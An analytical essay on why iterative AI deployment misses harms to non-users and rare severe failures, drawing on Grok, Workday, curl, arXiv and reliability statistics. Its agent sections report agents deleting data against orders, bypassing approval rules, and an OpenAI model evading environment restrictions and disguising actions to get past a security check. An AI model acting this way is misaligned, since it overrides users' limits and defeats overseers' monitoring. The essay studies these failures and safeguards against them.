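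In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They had AI models classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Its total is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

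The period looked successful in X's usage figures. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

The people in the pictures, journalists and outside researchers raised the alarm. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. By 5 January AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had analysed 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images. On 2 January India demanded action and French prosecutors promised an investigation. Musk's first public reaction, the same day, was a laughing emoji. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. On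 14 January, three weeks after the feature's launch, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

Three weeks is quick for a harm that users enjoyed, probably mainly because Grok posted the images in public. Its separate app and website produced them in private, and X's restrictions did not cover either. Reporters could still make nude images of real people there on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters also found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

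By then the company had known about the problem for months, so a lack of feedback cannot fully explain the failure. Better feedback helps only if the developer intends to act on it. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports that X had filed under the Act assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

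Regulators moved quickly at first. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave the company four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before the block (Ofcom, 2026). In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, and its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), showed no provisional finding against X. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and had not decided it by 3 December. Pressure in the first two weeks seems to have achieved more than the formal proceedings have so far.

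Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

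### False accusations in private conversations

A chatbot can also wrong a named person in a conversation they never see. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. It answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, and did not publish it.

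Walters sued OpenAI for defamation the following month. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Riehl had not believed the answer, OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Walters had shown no loss. Riehl, a careful user, caught the error within hours, but the lawsuit took two years and did not require OpenAI to change anything.

Walters could sue only because the user doubted the answer and Walters learned of it. If a landlord asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant, believes an invented fraud conviction and lets the flat to someone else, the harm is greater, but the tenant doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. Court cases are therefore likely to involve the least damaging false accusations.

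Even when a victim's complaint reaches the developer, the developer may correct only that error. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers rather than print certain names. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT's answers falsely described him as having been imprisoned for bribery, when he had helped expose the bribery. Blocking a name protects that person, but it also stops the chatbot from giving accurate information about anyone with the same name, and it doesn't stop the model from generating false accusations against other people.

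### Applicants rejected by software

When an employer uses AI to screen job applications, the employer is the user. It sees a shortlist of decent candidates and may be satisfied. It never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done, and those applicants see only a rejection.

Suppose the software passes 10% of younger applicants on to a recruiter, but only 6% of equally qualified applicants over 40 (invented figures). It rejects 94 of every 100 older applicants, and would still reject 90 at the younger applicants' rate. An older applicant who blamed bias for a rejection would therefore be wrong about 96% of the time. Yet anyone with the records of 1,000 applicants from each group could easily see the difference, since 100 younger applicants would pass and only 60 older ones, a gap more than three times the standard error. Detecting the error requires comparing the groups, and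 the employer and the software company hold the data needed to do that.

Derek Mobley has been trying to obtain such a comparison since February 2023, when he sued Workday, whose hiring software many large employers use. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday and was turned down each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, a hint that software had made the decision. Most applicants don't get even that hint. Four other people over 40 joined him, alleging that they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and got almost no interviews, according to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). So many rejections suggest that something is wrong, but a weak CV or a bad job market could also cause them. Workday denies that its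 software discriminates.

In that order, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants as well. Workday had argued that their circumstances differed too much for one case. Lin answered that they all shared the alleged injury of losing the right to compete on equal terms, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday also objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to leave its victims uninformed, according to JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*.

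Those people have been hard to find because applicants deal with the employer and may not know whose software it uses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that publishing Workday's customer list could harm the company. Under the procedure outlined in its *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, people who want to join must therefore enter the employers' names themselves, so someone who applied for 80 jobs in 2021 would have to remember where.

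The central question is whether the software has a disparate impact on people over 40, meaning that it disadvantages them, whether or not anyone intended it to. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits. On 6 July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring such claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two weeks earlier, she had also allowed claims under California law to remain in the case.

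None of these rulings decides whether the software is biased. The collective that Mobley proposed covers applications since 24 September 2020, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. By July 2026 the earliest of those rejections were almost six years old. In that time no one had published a comparison that could clear the software, and if it did disadvantage older people, some of them will have retired before anyone proves it.

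### Unpaid work for reviewers and maintainers

A small team maintains curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. In January 2024 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained publicly about detailed, polite but wrong reports that people had evidently written with language models. Someone could produce one in minutes and hope to be paid, while the team might spend hours establishing that the flaw did not exist.

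The share of reports describing a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to under 5% in 2025. Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026, two years after his first public complaint. By then the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

The curl team noticed the harm, and Stenberg identified the type of failure almost immediately. But a chatbot's developer sees only a user who wanted help writing a bug report and got it. The curl team could not tell which product had written a given report, let alone correct that product. It could only remove the incentive by ending payment for reports, including those from researchers who did careful work.

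AI can also be very useful to the same maintainers. In September 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent Stenberg a long list of possible faults found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. The reports that burdened maintainers came from people who passed on a model's output without checking it, and a developer who looked only at average quality could miss them.

The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has a similar problem. It announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that it would limit each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October, which it described as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". If a moderator spends five minutes on each paper (an invented figure), the additional 20,000 a month take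 nearly 1,700 hours, the work of about ten full-time moderators. But no single paper takes anyone more than five minutes, and a reader who gives up on a dull one moves on to the next.

ArXiv could detect the growth in AI-assisted papers through its submission counts and its moderators. A year before it capped submissions per author, its computer science section stopped accepting most review articles and opinion papers that had not passed peer review, because language models had made them so easy to write. Neither measure has reduced total submissions, which rose again in October 2026, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. The cap does little if the growth comes from more people submitting. Some of the additional papers are presumably good ones that AI helped their authors finish.

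### Courts, journalists and regulators as part of iteration

Supporters of iterative deployment could reply that these cases count in its favour. OpenAI has always argued that society should learn from releases too, and it learns partly through courts, newspapers, regulators and public complaint. If those count as feedback, then X's restrictions in January were a successful iteration. Outsiders found a fault that looked like good news in the company's own figures, and within three weeks they got at least part of it corrected.

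However, almost everything about that case helped it get attention. The images were public, and people needed no explanation to find them repellent. Some of the victims were famous. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told several newspapers about fake images of herself and sued xAI on 15 January. The company countersued. Many of the other women were ordinary X users who benefited from the attention that prominent victims attracted but could not have attracted it themselves.

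A harm that is small for each person is much harder to correct in this way. If an AI product wastes $20 worth of time for each of a million people, the total loss is $20 million, but nobody sues or rings a newspaper over $20. Collective lawsuits exist partly for such cases, but lawyers can bring one only after somebody has identified the common cause and a defendant. Mobley had Workday's name and a long series of rejections, while a moderator with a thin paper has no defendant to name and usually no legal claim.

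It is also doubtful that curl's and arXiv's responses count as iteration. They adapted to AI, as OpenAI hopes society will, but the people who were harmed also had to devise the remedy and bear the burden of it. No AI developer had to change a model, and people can send the same output to another project that still offers rewards.

Outside scrutiny also depends on access to data. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into AI-generated sexual images by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected data from X. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was still pending when the group published its estimates of Grok's images. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including giving researchers too little access to data, according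 to IT-Online. Researchers could still count Grok's public posts, but no outsider can take a random sample of private conversations or hiring decisions.

### Channels built for non-users

Some laws now give non-users a place to complain. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national regulator about a suspected breach of the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is investigating X. In the United States, people can ask a platform to remove an intimate image of them, real or AI-generated, that was published without their consent, and they do not need an account or a lawyer to do so. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

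This duty did not yet apply in January, and it would have dealt with only part of the Grok problem. The law covers nudity and sexual acts, so most pictures of women in bikinis fall outside it. Victims also have to know that an image exists before they can request its removal. At the rate of 6,700 images an hour that the researcher Genevieve Oh measured on 5 and 6 January, Grok would have posted more than 320,000 others within the 48 hours allowed for removing the first. The Act requires platforms to remove images, but not to fix the generator that made them. Civil liberties groups also warn that people could use false requests to remove lawful posts, since platforms have little time to check. Still, when one company owns both the platform and the generator, its staff could notice a sudden rise in requests and act on it.

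Job applicants need a different remedy because they do not know they have anything to report. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, which a rejected applicant cannot do. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so they could not have tested the main claim against Workday, which alleges age discrimination.

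Compliance has been poor too. Researchers checked 391 employers in the city and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received two in two years, according to an audit by the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Relying on complaints defeats the law's purpose, because the people affected cannot see the errors it addresses. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

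Public incident databases collect harms from any source, whoever was using the system. The AI Incident Database had more than 1,600 reports by 2026, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had over 17,000 that a language model had gathered from news coverage. The first of these depends heavily on journalists, and Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that it therefore overrepresents events that attract attention or fit a current debate. She adds that many harms never take the form of a separate event. The effects of relying too much on AI at school are one of her examples, and the burden on arXiv's readers looks like another. One entry can also cover a single case or a great many, so the number of entries says little about how common a failure is. (Legal duties to report severe incidents bypass the press, but apply to few events.)

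A newer method relies less on journalists because it uses people's own posts about AI. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without needing a list of harms in advance. Several subcategories cover people affected by someone else's use of AI, such as job candidates, delivery drivers paid by an algorithm and targets of fake sexual images. Other posts came from people worried about doctors entering their details into AI tools without asking.

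Rowe and colleagues say that this method can shorten detection from months to days. In their best example, posts expressing grief increased within days of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o in August 2025. But like the researchers who studied Vioxx, they were working in hindsight, and nobody has yet tested how many false alarms the method would raise in continuous use. The people in this example were also users, who already had a way to reach OpenAI.

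The method is weaker for non-users. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Some of the people posting are non-users, such as rejected job applicants, but the model correctly identified who had been using the AI in only 67% of the cases checked, its worst result among six labels. A developer could not reliably count harms to non-users from these data. Mining Reddit also makes errors easier to report but no easier to notice, so it would miss a job applicant who never suspects the software.

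Testers can find some of these harms before anyone is hurt. A tester with photographs of a few consenting volunteers could have found the Grok fault in an afternoon, before the feature launched. For hiring software, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the year of graduation. At the invented rates above, 1,000 pairs would be enough to expose the gap, and the auditor would not need anyone's personnel records. The burden on reviewers would take longer to measure, because it depends on what thousands of users do with a model after its release. Developers could ask projects like curl and arXiv what share of their submissions was worthless before and after the release of each new model. Curl already tracks how many of its reports are genuine.

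## Rare actions with severe consequences

If a coding agent deletes a clinic's only copy of its appointment records, the agent's developer will probably hear about it within hours. But the first report comes after the harm, and updating the agent won't bring the records back.

To prevent such a failure, a developer has to judge the risk before the first case occurs. Often its main evidence is a trial in which nothing went badly wrong, which is weak evidence about rare events.

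### What a clean trial shows

Suppose a failure happens in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent. The chance that n sessions contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean trial would have been unlikely, so a clean trial is a reason to rule out large values. Statisticians usually rule out any value that would have produced a clean trial less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves

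(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one of every million sessions, on average (all figures in this example are invented). If the developer tests it in 100,000 sessions, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. If the developer then releases the agent and people start 10 million sessions a day, the disaster will happen about ten times a day.

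The developer could not have known even that much from its trial. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 100,000, or about 300 failures a day at 10 million sessions a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take a trial of 30 million sessions without a failure, the number in three days of full release.

The calculation also assumes that sessions fail independently, but some faults are triggered by an event that affects many sessions at once. An agent might mishandle the night the clocks change, or a new version of a popular accounting program. A trial that finishes before such an event won't include any sessions affected by it, however large the trial is. When the event happens, thousands of copies of the agent may fail on the same day.

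Rare disasters make measured averages unreliable. Suppose one session in 100 costs somebody $1, and one in a million costs somebody $10 million. The true average is $10.01 a session, and all but a cent of it comes from the rare case. In about nine out of ten trials of 100,000 sessions, the developer would see only the small losses and estimate the average at about one cent, a thousand times too low. In the tenth, a disaster would push the estimate to $100 or more, at least ten times too high. The estimate would be correct on average over many trials, but the developer runs only one and will usually get the low answer. A/B tests have the same weakness.

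### Reliability testing for aircraft and cars

Engineers met this problem long before language models. For civil aircraft, regulators commonly ask that critical systems suffer a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a complex program meets such a standard. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another s hours without one is

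t / (t + s).

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no other reason to trust it can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, which would take more than 100,000 years on a single machine. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the program could make a stronger claim, but nearly all of their confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

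Littlewood and Strigini also examined fixing each fault as it appears, which is how iterative deployment works. In the testing of one command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the fix are weaker evidence of the system's reliability after it.

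A popular AI product can accumulate five thousand years of use in under four weeks if people start 10 million ten-minute sessions a day. Use at this scale will therefore expose many of these faults, but only by causing failures for customers.

Computing is now cheap enough for a developer to simulate an enormous number of sessions before release, which relaxes one of the old limits on testing. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but stood by their basic message. They argued that as a test grows, doubts about the test itself become more important, such as whether the program that checks the results would detect a failure. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, although people often cite one. The limit depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation someone can feasibly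 observe.

Self-driving cars make the point with real numbers. For Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), the benchmark was human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they do as well, or better:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
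|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if the cars have no failures at all (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The 275 million miles again come from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles.

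Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the company would only now be approaching the first figure in the table, after years of public service. Waymo has also changed its software and added cities over that time, so the miles do not all test the same system.

Common failures became measurable much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of these miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The robotaxis therefore had roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to be chance. Human drivers would have caused about half a death on average over the same distance, so even zero deaths would have shown very little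 about whether the robotaxis were less deadly.

Critics of Kalra and Paddock object that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, quotes Strigini defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion as correct if accident-free driving is the only evidence. Developers can add other evidence, and most remedies for rare failures are attempts to do so.

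### When a correction can still come in time

Some rare failures need less proof than this. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. A writing assistant that sometimes picks a clumsy phrase is in a low-stakes situation. In a high-stakes situation, one decision can do damage that people cannot undo or tolerate. The extreme case is an AI system that could take control away from people, which is why some researchers argue that alignment must succeed on one critical try.

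Christiano drew the distinction to divide up a research problem. If the stakes are low, a developer can keep training the system on good judgements of its behaviour, and the training will correct errors before they add up. If the judgements are poor, the developer still has time to correct a failure but may not learn of it. Sycophantic advice is mostly low-stakes in this sense, yet training on users' approval made it worse.

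The harm an AI's mistake causes also depends on the system it acts in. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which was fast enough to limit most of the harm a chatbot does. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too quickly for any feedback process to stop it. If the company had kept a copy that the agent could not reach, it might have recovered within an afternoon.

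### What agents change

A person usually reads a command suggested by a chatbot before running it, but an agent may run hundreds of commands before anybody looks. If each action had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster (an invented figure), a request that took 500 actions would have about a one in 2,000 chance. A developer that moved from short tasks to long ones but kept counting sessions rather than actions could miss this increase, because a session with 500 actions would still count as one trial.

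Wang and colleagues searched two public databases for cases in which a deployed AI agent failed the people who used or encountered it. They defined agents broadly enough to include chatbots, and found 695 incidents. In 242 of them, the agent led the work and a person only delegated, approved or watched. All 12 failure types they identified also occurred when a person took part in every step, and more autonomy mainly changed what people could still do about the failure.

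A user asked an agent to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. Another agent began deleting a person's email in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database even though its user had explicitly ordered a freeze on all changes. An Amazon agent meant to fix a bug took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, which affected people who had never interacted with the agent.

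These incidents show what can happen, but not how often. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts depend on which failures became public, and the databases miss many of those too. When they compared incidents with "agent" in the title, only six of 30 appeared in both databases.

In the Amazon case, the agent had also inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. Past sessions without failures are weaker evidence of safety once an agent gains new permissions. Suppose an assistant has read people's email in 10 million sessions without deleting a message, because it had no ability to delete one. If its developer then adds a delete function, none of those sessions show whether the assistant will use it safely. Inherited permissions make this problem worse, since people may not realise that the agent has gained a new ability.

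A user who has watched an agent do 200 tasks correctly is likely to stop watching, so a run of successes can make the next failure more harmful without making it more likely. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision had lapsed while the system was still working as expected.

### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, describes how one of the company's own models misbehaved internally. The model could work alone for very long periods. Two months before publishing this report, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. After the model went through the existing safety tests, OpenAI gave a limited number of people inside the company access to it, under monitoring.

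In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. It had instructions to share its results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but under the benchmark's rules, participants post theirs publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when restrictions on their environment stopped them from posting there. The new one kept trying for about an hour, got past the restrictions and posted its results. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure seems to have been harmless, though nobody could have reversed it.

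In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its actions and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing so to get past the check. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not.

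OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which it had been doing poorly. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then retested the model in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, it caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

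OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. This is fair on the facts it gives. The tests had missed the behaviour, and real use revealed it while few people had access and the company could still pause the model. Waiting for better tests might not have helped, since OpenAI wrote them only after seeing the incidents.

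But the signal came from monitoring inside the company, where staff could read the model's actions and reasoning. Customers had no access to the model. Even if they had, their feedback might well have missed the same conduct, because a person who asked for a solution and got one has little reason to complain about how the model found it. The episode is good evidence for a small release under close observation, but much weaker evidence of what a developer would learn from releasing a model to millions of people and reading their ratings.

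The failures also were probably not very rare, since they appeared in limited use. A tendency that surfaces once in a million sessions would most likely have gone unseen before and after the pause. OpenAI does not say how many sessions there have been since it restored access, so outsiders cannot apply the rule of three to those clean weeks.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

The rule of three uses only whether each session failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same trial by measuring how close each request came to a failure. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a request that got a safe answer once might get a dangerous one in one attempt out of 1,000. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a dangerous answer the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the request many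 times, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

Jones and colleagues then look at the most dangerous requests in the sample. If p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n requests, then −ln(−ln p) tends to rise linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the trial and extend it to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of requests. A developer can therefore get a warning even if no answer in the trial was harmful.

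Their main experiments concerned requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. The average gap was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large, although mostly for tiny probabilities. Underestimates are more worrying for safety because they give false reassurance, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

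In a smaller but more realistic test, any answer containing a key detail of the instructions counted as a failure. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether at least one request would produce such an answer in more than half of its attempts.

This accuracy is useful for deciding where to test harder, but I doubt that anyone should approve a release based on it. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the samples, whereas a year of use at 10 million sessions a day is more than 36,000 times the size of a 100,000-session trial. The method also assumes that later requests resemble earlier ones, and attackers have good reason to send different ones. Jones and colleagues studied misaligned actions such as seeking power by asking models multiple-choice questions about what they would do, not by observing agents act. Any inference from samples is weaker if a model behaves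 differently when someone is testing it.

Newer work has not yet closed these gaps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst case among unseen requests, with a more efficient method for estimating each request's risk. But its test used only 7,725 requests, many of them paraphrases of one another, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The forecast therefore covered only about 2.3 times as many requests as the sample.

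### Near misses

Aviation learns more from its experience by collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

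Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report such events confidentially to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. People are more willing to report to NASA because it has no power to punish anyone.

The statistical advantage of counting near misses can be large. Suppose that for every disaster an agent causes, it starts the same action another 100 times but something stops it (an invented ratio). If disasters occur once per million sessions, a trial of 100,000 sessions has a 9.5% chance of containing a disaster, but should contain about ten near misses. The chance of seeing no near misses is less than one in 20,000.

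Developers of agents are well placed to collect near misses, since a monitor can log every action it blocks, but they still have to recognise which incidents are near misses. OpenAI gave a low severity rating to an incident in which a model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the outcome was trivial, but an aviation investigator would ask what would have happened if it had run, and on a more important machine.

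A ratio between near misses and disasters holds only if both have the same causes. Minor and fatal road accidents differ in speed, alcohol use and many other factors, so Waymo's low crash rate is some evidence, but not proof, that its cars will cause few deaths. Similarly, how often an agent tries to delete the wrong file may not help predict whether it would ever send confidential data to a stranger. Each company also sees only its own near misses, as United did. OpenAI's account in July was a voluntary exception, and AI companies have no equivalent of NASA to report near misses to.

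### Staged permissions and separate safeguards

A developer can also limit the harm from failures while still learning from deployment. In congressional testimony titled *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) compared autonomous cars to teenage drivers, who need experience on the road to become safe but endanger others while they get it. At the time, a manufacturer could sell at most 2,500 cars a year under a safety-based exemption from federal design standards, and lawmakers were considering a limit of 100,000. Kalra proposed allowing a smaller number first and raising the limit only after the cars had proved safe in use.

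An agent could receive permissions in stages. It might begin by reading files, then draft changes for a person to approve, then make changes that the user can undo. Permission to delete data or send money would come last.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula helps to show how fast use can grow at each stage of deployment. After t sessions without a failure, an observer who knows nothing else about the system would give a 1 in 2 chance that the next t sessions will also be free of failures, but only a 1 in 11 chance for the next 10t. These odds are pessimistic for a system that has passed good tests. Still, if a developer doubles the number of sessions at each stage, a new failure will probably occur only once or twice before the developer can react. If the developer goes from 100,000 sessions to 10 million in a day, the failure may occur a hundred times. The count of clean sessions has to start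 again whenever the system gets a new permission, and competition gives developers a reason to skip stages.

Staging does not help when even one failure is unacceptable. For such cases, Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be extremely reliable. Draft British guidance for nuclear power stations set the assumed failure rate of safety-critical software no lower than once in every 10,000 times it had to act, however reliable the software seemed. The stations also relied on separate protection.

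The same approach would suit the clinic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent wrongly deletes the records in one task out of 10,000 and a separate backup fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the clinic loses its records once in 10 million tasks. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million tasks without a loss. Testing the two parts separately would take about 30,000 tasks without a wrongful deletion for the agent and 3,000 successful restorations for the backup.

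The weak point is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A backup adds almost no protection if the agent has permission to delete it too, as the one in Cursor evidently did. A backup also cannot undo the leak of a document or a payment that has left the bank.

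### Legal duties to report severe incidents

Legislators have started to require reports of the worst failures, so that a developer cannot keep the lesson to itself. The main duties on developers of advanced models now stand as follows:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
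| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 and enforcement powers since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay |

A voluntary EU code of practice, which most large developers have signed, sets more precise deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

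These reporting duties mostly begin after someone is hurt. In California, reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it. Even if no one is hurt, an incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

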